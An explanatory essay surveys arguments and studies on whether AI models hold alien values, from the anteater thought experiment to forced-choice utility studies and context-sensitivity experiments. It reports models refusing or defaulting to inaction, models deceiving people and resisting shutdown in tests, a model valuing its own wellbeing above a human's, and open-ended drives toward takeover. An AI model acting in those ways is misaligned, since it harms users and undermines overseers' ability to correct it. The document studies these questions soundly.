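Most arguments for alien values are about content. They share a core that we can set out in four steps:

1. There are enormously many possible goals.
2. The goals that humans would recognise as worthwhile are a tiny share of them.
3. Training fixes a system's behaviour only in the cases it meets during training, and many different goals produce the same behaviour there.
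4. So the goal a trained system ends up with is probably not one of ours.

The third step is easiest to see with two agents who agree on every ordinary case. In a setting borrowed from Conitzer, suppose a protector wants as few ants as possible to be eaten, while a hunter wants to kill as many anteaters as possible beside an ant colony. The protector's utility (a number that is higher for outcomes the agent prefers) is minus the number of ants eaten, and the hunter's is the number of anteaters killed.

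On an ordinary day one anteater turns up, and it will eat 5,000 ants if nobody stops it. Later, both agents learn how to farm. They could release 1,000 anteaters and kill them all, but 50 of them would each eat 5,000 ants before being killed.

| Option | Ants eaten | Anteaters killed | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day: spear the anteater | 0 | 1 | Both |
| Ordinary day: ignore it | 5,000 | 0 | Neither |
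| Farming possible: farm and release | 250,000 | 1,000 | The hunter |
| Farming possible: don't farm | 0 | 0 | The protector |

A trainer who rewarded each agent after every ordinary day would reward them equally, and could not tell them apart even after ten thousand such days. The hunter never deceived anyone; the two agents wanted different things but behaved the same way until a new option appeared.

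Yudkowsky and Soares support the same step with an analogy to evolution in their 2025 book. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, because they left more descendants. In the example, aliens who know this try to predict what humans will want to eat once they can make whatever they like. According to *And it was surprisingly good*, a blog post about the example, the aliens would predict bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes. People invented ice cream instead. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, in the same way, knowing exactly how developers trained an AI would not tell us what it will want.

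The post also describes preparing the dish, and its title reports that it tastes good. This helps the critics a little, because the aliens would have been roughly right about human tastes. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that an agent's favourite option is what matters. People who can buy ice cream hardly ever eat bear fat, however good it is, and an AI that mildly liked human happiness might likewise give us up for something it liked more.

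The weakest step is the move to the conclusion. The first two premises are about the number of possible goals, which gives us a probability only if every goal is equally likely, and training doesn't pick goals at random. Suppose that one human-like goal and a million foreign ones all fit the training record. If training is equally likely to arrive at any of them, the chance of the human-like goal is about one in a million. If training is a million times likelier to arrive at the human-like goal than at any particular foreign one, the chance is about a half. So the argument needs a claim about which goals training favours, and that claim doesn't follow from the size of the space of possible minds.

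### What training on human text changes

Language models are first trained to predict a vast amount of human writing, so training does not pick a mind at random from all possible minds. To predict that writing well, a network has to represent what people mean by honesty, kindness and harm. Carlsmith argues that having these concepts so early makes them more likely to shape the model's motives.

Carlsmith thinks this also weakens the comparison with evolution. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors care about inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of their genes they passed on, including through relatives), because nobody had that concept until recently. Developers who reward honest replies are training a network that already has a concept of honesty, which the reward could teach it to value. He grants that a system can know what honesty means without caring about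 it.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training on human text makes human concepts more prominent in a model's thinking, but they argue that "this doesn't help much" in *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the problem to getting the works of Shakespeare from a million monkeys at typewriters. Settling for the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the typing errors would improve the monkeys' chances enormously, but the chances would still be astronomically bad. In terms of the calculation above, human text might make a human-like goal a million times more likely, but far more than a million foreign goals may be competing with it.

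That is possible, but monkeys typing at random are a poor model of training because nobody corrects them. Gradient descent adjusts a network after every batch of guesses, which is how a language model can learn to reproduce *Hamlet*. Critics would do better to ask whether those corrections change a model's motives or only its words.

Yudkowsky argues that a language model can predict people without being like them, and compares it to an actor. To play a drunk well, an actor has to know how drunk people talk and walk, but doesn't have to drink, and would probably perform worse after drinking. During the first phase of training, a network learns to continue both a scammer's letter and a doctor's, and it can't share the values of both writers.

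The actor analogy is a good reason not to infer human values from skill at predicting humans, but a weaker reason to expect alien ones. A human actor has wishes apart from the role because the actor had a life before learning to act and still has one offstage. The analogy assumes that a network has some counterpart to that life, and goals that belong to none of its characters. Fine-tuning also rewards the network for playing one helpful character over and over. By the end, the network may have no goals other than that character's, and the analogy is not evidence either way.

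Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, makes a more confident case for human-like values in an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He agrees with Yudkowsky that human values are complex, and that an arbitrary mind would therefore be unlikely to share them. But he thinks the same complexity makes them hard to fake. He argues that lies soon become very complicated to keep up, and that people who live for a long time in a foreign culture often end up adopting it sincerely.

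Goertzel concludes that a system will very probably come to act on human values if people teach it those values consistently, through real interactions, while its intelligence rises to the human level. He adds the condition that the system has too little spare computing power to keep pretending to hold them.

A system can fail to hold the values it was taught without pretending to hold them. The hunter wasn't pretending, and a passion for killing anteaters is simpler than a concern for everything that might harm a colony. If limited resources push a system towards the simplest goal that fits its training, that goal could be an alien one.

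Goertzel also expects that an AI with human values would change them radically as it improved itself, which could make them alien to us. This doesn't worry him, because he thinks the values of humans who carefully upgraded their own brains would change in much the same way, just as we have dropped values that cavemen considered essential.

This applies only to systems that learn from human text. The threat described in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* comes from a different design, a "brain-like" agent that learns by reinforcement. According to the post, such an agent could differ from a language model as much as a human differs from a frogfish. If the most powerful systems are of that kind, the reply based on human text will be much weaker.

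### Whether safe motives have to be human-like

Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote the essay in November 2025, thinks it quite plausible that advanced AI will turn out to have strange motives. Some of the reasoning that models wrote out in tests by Apollo Research and OpenAI struck him as creepy and alien. But he points out that when models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons we can recognise, such as being helpful, completing the task or playing a persona. He had not yet seen a worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a bizarre goal.

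He also complains that pessimists count a model's strange behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, and don't count good behaviour there as evidence that it is easier. The complaint is fair, though good behaviour is informative only if the situation is new in a relevant way. A day with two anteaters would be new to the hunter, for example, but his good behaviour that day would be little evidence of his values.

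Carlsmith's main argument is that Yudkowsky and Soares concentrate on one kind of AI, which Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign". It would have goals for the long-term future, and we would trust it to pursue them as hard as it could, with nobody able to correct it. Carlsmith accepts that a sovereign's values would have to be almost exactly right. But he would rather build AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and he thinks larger errors would be tolerable in that kind of AI. Image classifiers make mistakes that no human would make, and people still find them reliable enough to use.

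The errors are tolerable because the important motives apply to actions instead of outcomes. An agent that wants to minimise lying might tell one lie today to prevent five tomorrow, but an agent with a rule against lying considers only whether the statement it is about to make would be a lie, and if so, doesn't make it. Similarly, a hunter who firmly refused to release anteaters near a colony would be a safe neighbour for the ants, whatever he wished for.

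Yudkowsky and Soares argue that strange drives lead to catastrophe because an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that is open-ended, so that a little more matter and energy would always satisfy it a little better. Carlsmith replies that such a drive gives the AI some reason to take over the world, but that other motives can outweigh it, including an aversion to the methods required and a fear of failing. He thinks their conclusion would follow only if taking over had almost no downside for the AI, so he also wants developers to limit what their systems can do.

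A determined agent will look for the nearest option that its rules don't cover. The hunter who won't release anteaters might dig a channel that leads wild ones to the colony. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and adds that strange motives make it harder to predict how a rule will apply in a new case. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AI that is smarter than us and has alien drives. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether relying on such AI could work at all.

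In his next essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith rejects the idea that we need AIs we could trust as "dictators-of-the-universe", but still thinks it important that AI systems do philosophy the way humans do. That would matter in a case like the anteater farm, where someone has to decide how an old concept, such as protecting the colony, applies to something nobody had thought of.

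### How models' moral choices compare with people's

The simplest way to look for alien content in a model's values is to give models and people the same dilemmas and compare their answers. This can show whether models weigh familiar considerations differently, but not whether they value something people don't, such as heaps with a prime number of pebbles, because none of the available answers would serve that value.

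*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group or another. It compared the models with people on nine preferences, such as sparing more lives or sparing pedestrians over passengers. Commercial models and the larger open ones came fairly close to human judgments, although newer versions were not reliably closer than older ones. But Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld".

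A sound comparison therefore has to vary the wording for both models and people. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) did this in four studies, published in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), they first tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 on 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on wrongdoing, and 9 problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. A representative sample of 285 Americans answered the same questions.

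The models were more altruistic than the people, but they also had a stronger omission bias, a preference for inaction even when acting would do more good. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports answers to questions about helping others, such as whether to leave a job that you hate but that benefits many people. Human participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it did not. Some of the models' apparent altruism may therefore be omission bias.

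In the second study, with 474 participants, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas and found that most of the models were also biased towards answering "no". The models could therefore give opposite advice depending on whether they were asked about doing something or refraining from it. The third study replicated both results with 491 participants, using everyday quarrels from the online forum Reddit. According to 404 Media, rewording a question this way shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

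The omission bias is less alien than the bias towards the word "no". People also prefer harm that they allow to harm that they cause, so the omission bias is a stronger form of a human failing. The bias towards "no" is closer to the second sense of "alien", in which choices depend on something that no human value picks out, because it isn't a moral priority.

To find the source of the biases, the fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one that had only learned to predict text, one fine-tuned as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot had the biases. This gives some support to the reply from human text, because the model began to differ from people with the training that was supposed to make it behave well. However, the evidence comes from a single family of models.

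Two 2026 papers follow up on newer models. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents 218 dilemmas in two versions each. In one dilemma, you have hit a deer with your car. In the first version, a friend will kill the deer to end its suffering if you tell them to. In the second, the friend will kill it unless you stop them. Answering "no" means doing nothing in both versions, but the deer lives on in pain in the first and dies in the second.

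Eight models gave this double "no" in 6 to 55 percent of the dilemmas. Five more, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, did so in 6 to 25 percent. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones of the same family. The rate was 49 percent for the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and 11 percent for the one with 70 billion. Asking a model to state a moral principle before answering also lowered the rate on average, but it made some models say "yes" to both versions more often, which is just as inconsistent.

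These rates probably overstate how common the bias is, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which simulated moral philosophers disagreed, and the bias was greater on those dilemmas. There is no human sample for comparison. Since "no" always means doing nothing in this test, the results could reflect either a reluctance to act or a preference for the word itself.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates the possible causes of this bias. The study put 20 dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, more than 1.3 million times in total. It varied whether the question said "approve" or "oppose", which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels such as "A" and "B". Huang measured each bias on a scale from −1 to +1, where 0 means no bias.

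With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −0.91 towards "no", close to the maximum. The word itself accounted for −0.70, and favouring whichever answer came second accounted for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for rejecting things. GPT-5.6-Luna looked nearly unbiased on yes-or-no questions, but with neutral labels it had a preference of +0.42 for approving whatever the question proposed. So the lean towards "no" that Cheung and colleagues found is not a general feature of language models, and some of the newest lean towards approval.

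Huang also let the models answer in their own words and had other models classify the replies. Of about 23,000 replies, 97.5 percent committed to one course of action, and the replies agreed well with the models' numerical ratings of the same options, with a typical correlation of 0.87. Each model thus had a fairly steady view of each dilemma despite its habits with "yes" and "no", and the models broadly agreed about which dilemmas called for breaking a moral rule for the greater good. However, the stories never changed, and these well-known dilemmas may have been in the models' training data, so the steady views could be memories of what people have written about them.

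## Whether a model's choices fit one stable ranking

Huang found that models had a fairly steady view of each of 20 dilemmas, but steady views on separate questions don't necessarily form a consistent set of priorities. For example, someone could always choose tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea. No ranking of the three drinks fits all these choices, so we couldn't say which drink this person values most. To test whether a model has consistent priorities, researchers ask it to choose between many pairs of outcomes and check whether one ranking accounts for the choices.

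### How forced choice works

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used this method on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". The method, called forced choice, has four steps:

1. A prompt presents two outcomes as option A and option B and asks which the model would prefer. The model must answer with one letter, so it can't call the two equal.
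2. The researchers send the same prompt ten times, because the model draws each answer partly by chance.
3. They swap the two outcomes and repeat the process, so that a habit of answering "A" helps both outcomes equally.
4. A program gives every outcome a utility, choosing the numbers that best reproduce the recorded answers.

Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and testing them all would take a lot of computation. Mazeika and colleagues therefore started with a random selection of pairs, then added pairs whose outcomes had close estimated utilities or had appeared in few comparisons.

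The fourth step uses a formula named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of choosing A over B is then:

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) )

Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given number. Suppose A's mean utility is 1 higher than B's and both variances are 1. The difference divided by √2 is about 0.71, and Φ(0.71) is about 0.76, so the model should choose A about 76 percent of the time. If both variances were 4, it should choose A only about 64 percent of the time.

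The formula also predicts choices that nobody has recorded. Suppose a model chooses A over B 76 percent of the time and B over C equally often. If all the variances are 1, A's utility is 2 higher than C's, and the model should choose A over C 92 percent of the time. If it chose C half the time, the formula would not fit its choices. Researchers can therefore fit the utilities to some pairs and test them on others.

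Even the best models in the study sometimes gave the same letter when the two outcomes were swapped, with GPT-4o tending to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging over both orders then produces a 50–50 split, which the formula treats as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the split reflects real indifference, because the fitted utilities predict held-out choices much better after averaging. This is plausible, since a model with no preference still has to give an answer. But a user who asks only once may get an answer that depends on the order of the options.

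### Coherence rises with scale

Larger models had more decisive preferences, their choices fitted a single set of utilities better, and cycles like the one with the drinks were rarer. Fewer than 1 percent of triples formed a cycle in the largest models, compared with the 25 percent expected from a model choosing at random between each pair.

Mazeika and colleagues also found evidence of the ranking in the models' internal activity. They trained a simple program to estimate an outcome's utility from that activity, and in larger models its estimates predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

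Newer models show the same trend when they have to do the work they choose. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two questions or two professional tasks and then start on the one they picked. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. All 20 tended to avoid questions that called for an ethical judgment. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether such preferences make a model work harder and reported a null result.

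This is good evidence that the choices aren't random, and it counts against the idea that models have only unconnected habits. But many of the outcomes are easy to rank. Anyone who has read widely knows that most people would rather receive $500,000 than $10, and that an asteroid impact is worse than a government shutdown. A network that had learned how people usually rank outcomes would also be coherent and represent that ranking internally, whether or not it valued any of the outcomes itself. The models' utilities also became more alike as the models grew, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training text. So we learn more about a model's own priorities from comparisons that people disagree about or would refuse to make.

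### Exchange rates between lives

The study's fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They also implied that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model with such preferences may deny them when asked directly. If GPT-4o had these priorities and acted on them, that would support the claim that AI systems can acquire values foreign to ours, since no developer is likely to have intended them.

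An exchange rate is how much of one outcome a model treats as equal in worth to a given amount of another. To calculate one, the researchers measure the utility of saving various numbers of people in each group and fit a curve for each group X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Here N is the number of people and ln is the natural logarithm. The constant b is the utility of saving one person, because ln(1) is 0. The constant a is how quickly utility rises as the number grows. With a logarithm, going from 10 people to 20 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 200.

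To find how many lives in group X are worth one life in group Y, we set the two utilities equal and solve for N. If both groups have the same slope, a, the answer is:

N = e^((b_Y − b_X) / a)

The exchange rate depends exponentially on the gap between the groups, so a modest change in utility multiplies the rate. The table shows this for invented curves with a slope of 0.5 and all variances equal to 1.

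| Utility gap for one life each | How often the favoured life wins | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 0.35 | 60% | 2 to 1 |
| 0.80 | 71% | 5 to 1 |
| 1.15 | 79% | 10 to 1 |
| 1.50 | 86% | 20 to 1 |

If the gap falls from 1.15 to 0.80, the model chooses the favoured life 71 percent of the time instead of 79, but the exchange rate halves. The rate is even more sensitive when the curve is flatter. With a slope of 0.25, the same 0.35 change would alter the rate by a factor of four.

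A ten-to-one rate can therefore sound more extreme than the choices behind it. In the example, a model choosing between one favoured life and nine others would pick the favoured life only about 51 percent of the time. A high rate can also arise because the model is insensitive to numbers. If it barely distinguishes nine deaths from one, its curve is flat, and dividing by a small slope turns even a slight preference for one group into a large exchange rate. Such a model would still be biased, and its indifference to how many people die would be a serious fault, but neither is the same as a settled belief that one person is worth ten others.

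### Putting the choice inside a task

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, typing errors, rephrased questions and different option labels. They also changed little when the question came after a long record of software work. But that work had nothing to do with the choice, and the model answered the same bare question as before.

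In ordinary use, a model often has to make a value judgment in the middle of a piece of writing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's preferences stay the same when it does this. Four versions of the prompt told the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. They then gave it two options and told it to work through them in that format and choose one. A fifth, neutral version had only the question. The model could write up to 768 tokens before giving its choice. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

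#### Rankings of countries

Trhlik and colleagues' first experiment re-examined an audit by Francisco Kerche and colleagues, which had put 20.3 million paired questions about places to GPT-4o-mini. Kerche's team found that the model favoured the Global North, broadly the richer countries, and treated this bias as built into the technology. The new experiment used 15 countries and six questions. Four questions were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes" or "cooler people". The other two, on democracy and life expectancy, can be checked against published measures. In each context, each model compared every pair of countries 20 times in each order.

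For every model and question, they then tested whether the choices in one context differed from those in another by more than chance would explain. They found a significant difference in 37 percent of these comparisons. The figure was 40 percent for the questions of taste and 31 percent for the two factual ones.

Two control experiments on Llama-3.3-70B suggest that noise is unlikely to explain the effect of context. Changing the context made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons. Rewording the instructions, such as replacing "writing" a Reddit post with "composing" one, made a significant difference in 3 of 30. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, did so in 8 of 150, about the 5 percent expected by chance if temperature had no effect.

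The shifts were reliable but often small. On the questions of taste, changing the context moved a country by an average of about one place out of 15 in Llama-3.3-70B's rankings. Rewording moved countries by about a third of a place, averaged over all six questions.

The shifts also affected how strongly northern countries were preferred to southern ones. Trhlik and colleagues measured this by subtracting the average rank of the northern countries from that of the southern ones, so a larger gap means a stronger preference for the North. On questions of taste, Llama-3.3-70B had a gap of 2.68 places in the neutral version and 0.67 in a vlog script. On the factual questions, its gap was 7.5 in every context, the largest possible with seven northern and eight southern countries.

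All five models leaned more toward the South in vlog scripts than they did on average, and more toward the North in the neutral version. An audit that used only the neutral question would therefore have placed each model near the northern end of its range. On questions of taste, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-30B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the South overall.

#### Rankings of outcomes

The second experiment used 50 outcomes in the style of Mazeika and colleagues, covering money, human lives in seven world regions, animals, the powers of AI systems, the model's own survival, and world events such as nuclear war. With only 50 outcomes, the researchers could test all 1,225 pairs. They fitted a separate set of Thurstonian utilities for each context and fixed the utility of "no change" at zero in every set.

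The broad ranking changed little between contexts. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, averaged 0.96, and no context made nuclear war attractive. But a correlation over outcomes as different as a nuclear war and a one-dollar debt can stay high even when similar outcomes move considerably in the ranking. When Trhlik and colleagues compared each outcome's position between pairs of contexts, 21.9 percent of the comparisons showed a significant change. Averaged over the models, 60.8 percent of outcomes changed position significantly between at least two contexts.

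Significant changes were most common for outcomes about animals (34 percent of comparisons), followed by human lives (24 percent). Only 7 percent of comparisons about world events changed significantly. Part of the difference is that some outcomes are closer in utility than others. Averting one death in South Asia and averting one in Latin America should have nearly equal utilities, so a slight shift can reverse their order, but only a huge shift could rank nuclear war above a cure for Alzheimer's disease. A slight shift still matters if the model has to choose between the two regions.

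Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking of two outcomes from different domains changed with what it was writing. In a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above averting one death for six of the seven regions. In a vlog script it did so for two regions, and in the other three contexts for none. Either ranking is defensible, because an AI that escapes control might kill many people, but that danger is the same in an essay as in a news article.

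The next table shows how much each model moved. Its first column of results comes from the country experiment and the others from the outcome experiment.

| Model | Significant country comparisons | Significant outcome comparisons | Average change in an outcome's rank | Median shift in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 60 | 12.0% | 2.7 places | 1.69 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 of 60 | 17.4% | 1.5 places | 2.15 times |
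| Qwen3-30B | 21 of 60 | 29.4% | 3.0 places | 2.33 times |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 of 60 | 17.6% | 2.9 places | 2.49 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 60 | 33.0% | 2.6 places | 3.68 times |

Trhlik and colleagues describe Claude as the most sensitive to context and the small Llama as the least, and suggest that sensitivity grows with capability. The number of statistically significant changes supports this, but Claude's outcomes moved about as far as the small Llama's, and the larger Llama's moved least. Claude probably had more significant changes because it answers more consistently from one run to the next, which lets the test detect smaller shifts. Five models from four developers are also too few to establish a trend.

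#### How far exchange rates moved

For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues calculated the ratio of the two utilities in each of the five contexts, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. The median result, averaged over the five models, was 2.47. For a human life measured against a sum of money, the figure was 1.89.

This measure compares utilities, whereas the ten-to-one rates from Mazeika and colleagues compare numbers of lives. If the utility of saving a life goes from twice to four times that of receiving $1 million, that doesn't mean the life's dollar value has gone from $2 million to $4 million, because utility isn't proportional to money. The measure also becomes erratic when an outcome's utility is near zero. A shift from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles any ratio with that utility as the denominator, which helps explain why the top 5 percent of Mistral's pairs moved by a factor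 of more than 150. Because the measure uses the largest and smallest of five estimates, sampling noise alone would put it somewhat above 1. Comparing contexts two at a time gives a smaller typical shift of 1.55 times.

Even so, the result makes it hard to treat an exchange rate as a fixed fact about a model. The rate depends on the size of the gap between two utilities, and those gaps changed with the context even where the order stayed the same. The claim that GPT-4o trades ten American lives for one Japanese life describes its answers to one kind of question. Someone would have to test separately whether the same rate appears in a news article about two disasters.

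### Whether the imagined author's values are the model's

A vlog script is for someone else to speak, so a model that picks Brazil for its "cooler people" may be predicting what a vlogger would say, just as a model can write a corrupt executive's report for a novelist without being dishonest. If so, its own values needn't have changed.

Mazeika and colleagues provide some support for this reading. They began some prompts by telling a model that it was a particular American politician, then fitted utilities to its answers as usual. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. The same network can therefore produce very different rankings, depending on whom the prompt tells it to be. A vlog prompt might have the same effect by implying a persona without stating it.

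Some outcomes may also have changed meaning. In a bare question, "You owe someone $10,000" describes the model, but in a vlog script "you" could be the person on camera. If the sentence is about someone else, the model is judging a different outcome, so a different answer isn't instability.

This can't explain everything, because the rankings of human lives were among those that moved most, and a preventable death in South Asia is the same event whoever is speaking. Trhlik and colleagues also told Llama-3.3-70B what it was writing but made it choose a country immediately, with no reasoning. The contexts then differed significantly in 41 of 60 comparisons, up from 22. So the shifts weren't simply a result of arguments the model had just written in a character's voice, although the opening line alone might still have suggested an author.

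More seriously, the objection applies equally to the neutral version. If a vlog prompt elicits the preferences of an imagined vlogger, a bare question may elicit those of the helpful assistant that fine-tuning taught the model to play. We can't tell from the data which of these preferences, if either, are the model's own. The neutral version also wasn't an average of the others. In the experiment on outcomes, only the Reddit post produced more divergent rankings.

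Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether context changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects. We could tell the difference with a human ghostwriter, who might write speeches for both parties but still has only one vote, and may turn down a client whose views they can't stand. A comparable test would have a model write the vlogger's script and then, in the same conversation, decide for itself which of two charities receives a real donation. If its decisions stayed the same whatever it had been writing, that would be good evidence that it keeps one set of values while writing in different voices.

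Until someone runs such a test, the objection shows only that a model might have stable values of its own, and gives no reason to think that utilities from a bare question predict what the model will favour elsewhere. If an editor asks a model for an article on which of two famines deserves more aid, the editor will print the choice the model makes in that article, regardless of whose values it expresses.

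### Reading preferences from output probabilities

Forced choice estimates utilities from thousands of sampled answers. For some models, researchers can skip the sampling and read preferences from logits, the scores a network gives to every possible next token, as Buchanan and Foster (2026) do in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Software turns these scores into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the odds of answering "A" instead of "B" are e raised to the difference between their scores. If A scores 1 point higher, it gets about 73 percent of the answers, close to the 76 percent in the Thurstonian example.

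Economists have long used this formula for human choices, inferring the utilities from what people choose. Here researchers can observe the scores directly, at least in models whose weights are public. But the formula fits any network that selects tokens this way, including an untrained one, so being able to call the scores "utilities" is no evidence that a model wants anything. The evidence has to come from whether the scores remain consistent across different prompts.

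Buchanan and Foster tested this with investment choices. In each prompt, they gave the model the expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk) of two portfolios and asked it to choose one by answering with a single letter. They tested seven open models and five commercial ones, and estimated the commercial models' preferences mostly from repeated answers.

In some ways the models chose like textbook investors. All twelve always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts. Their choices rarely formed cycles. When they chose one portfolio over a second and the second over a third, eleven models also chose the first over the third at least 95 percent of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 86 percent of the time.

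The models did worse when the options differed only in their letter. If the same portfolio is offered as both A and B, an impartial chooser would split its answers evenly. On a scale where 1 is an even split and 0 means always giving the same letter, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. Favoring one letter here would not lose an investor money, because the portfolios are identical. It also fits the suggestion by Mazeika and colleagues that a model falls back on one letter when it is indifferent.

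Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others exposed a more serious failure. It should not affect the choice between the original two, but it changed the odds between them in every model. Scores on this test ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 to 0.92 for the small Llama, with 1 meaning no change. Both Claude models scored about 0.5, and a score of 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength isn't. Exchange rates depend on strength, so this experiment, which did not involve vloggers or imagined authors, gives a further reason to distrust them.

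Buchanan and Foster then summarised each model's attitude to risk in one number, β. They calculated a portfolio's utility as μ − βR, where μ is now the expected return and R is the square of the standard deviation plus the square of the return. A positive β means the model dislikes risk. All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 for the smaller Qwen 3 to 0.011 for Ministral 3.

That difference can reverse a decision. Suppose a safe portfolio has a return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10, and a risky one has a return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 35. R is 125 for the first and 1,325 for the second. With a β of 0.003, the safe portfolio has a utility of about 4.6 and the risky one about 6.0, so the model chooses the risky one. With a β of 0.011, the utilities are about 3.6 and −4.6, and the model chooses the safe one. An investor who asked only for the better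 portfolio would get different advice depending on the model.

Fine-tuning easily changed these preferences, which the paper's title calls "innate". Buchanan and Foster trained the small Llama towards a β of 0.0001, which means near-indifference to risk, and in a separate run towards 0.0045. On portfolios outside the training data, they measured 0.000087 and 0.00456. Both versions also became nearly impartial between identical portfolios. A developer can therefore train a model to have a chosen attitude to risk, at least on questions in the same format as the training.

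The evidence covers only hypothetical investments, and people's attitudes to risk often differ between areas of life. Standard financial advice also favors caution, and it will have appeared many times in the models' training data, so risk aversion in these investment choices may reveal little about how the models would weigh risks to human lives.

Each choice was also a single token, given without reasoning first. A model's preferences may be less stable when it reasons before choosing. When Trhlik and colleagues stopped Qwen3-30B from reasoning before it chose between outcomes, the median shift in its exchange rates fell from a factor of 2.33 to 1.36.

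## Whether stated values survive changes of wording, language, length and role

Besides using forced choice, researchers have asked models about their values in different words, languages and roles, and at greater length, while keeping the issue the same. Each change tests something different. A model that reverses its view when someone rewords a question is responding to the words more than to the issue. If it reverses its view when the question is translated, it may have learned different norms from the texts in each language.

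### Repeating the question

To tell whether new wording changed a model's answer, researchers need to know how often the answer changes by chance. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, gave four small models the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a psychological survey in which respondents rate how similar they are to each of 40 people described. In ten identical runs, GLM4-9B changed its rating of every description at least once, while Mistral-7B never changed any.

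Mistral-7B kept only 20.51 percent of its ratings after minor changes to the prompt, such as paraphrases and spelling mistakes, although it had looked like the model with settled values. Giving the same answer ten times shows only that one answer is far more probable than the others for that exact prompt.

The models Zhang and colleagues tested often chose different emojis in identical runs. The researchers call this variation "swing" and argue that a model's answers vary around a stable centre. To find that centre, they put 150,000 survey queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with the answers of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Most models' answers formed tight clusters outside every country's range. Of 21 representative models, 11 gave answers that varied less than those of people in the least varied country.

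That is some evidence of a stable centre, but the comparison may make the models look steadier than they are. A country contains many people who disagree, whereas each cluster comes from a single network. A fairer comparison would be with one person who answered the same survey many times.

### Rewording the question or the answers

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) ran an early large test in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, using GPT-4 to write more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics. They measured how consistent each model's answers were across paraphrases of a question, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Models with at least 34 billion weights were fairly consistent on all four tests. On paraphrases and related questions, they were at least as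 consistent as the 165 human participants.

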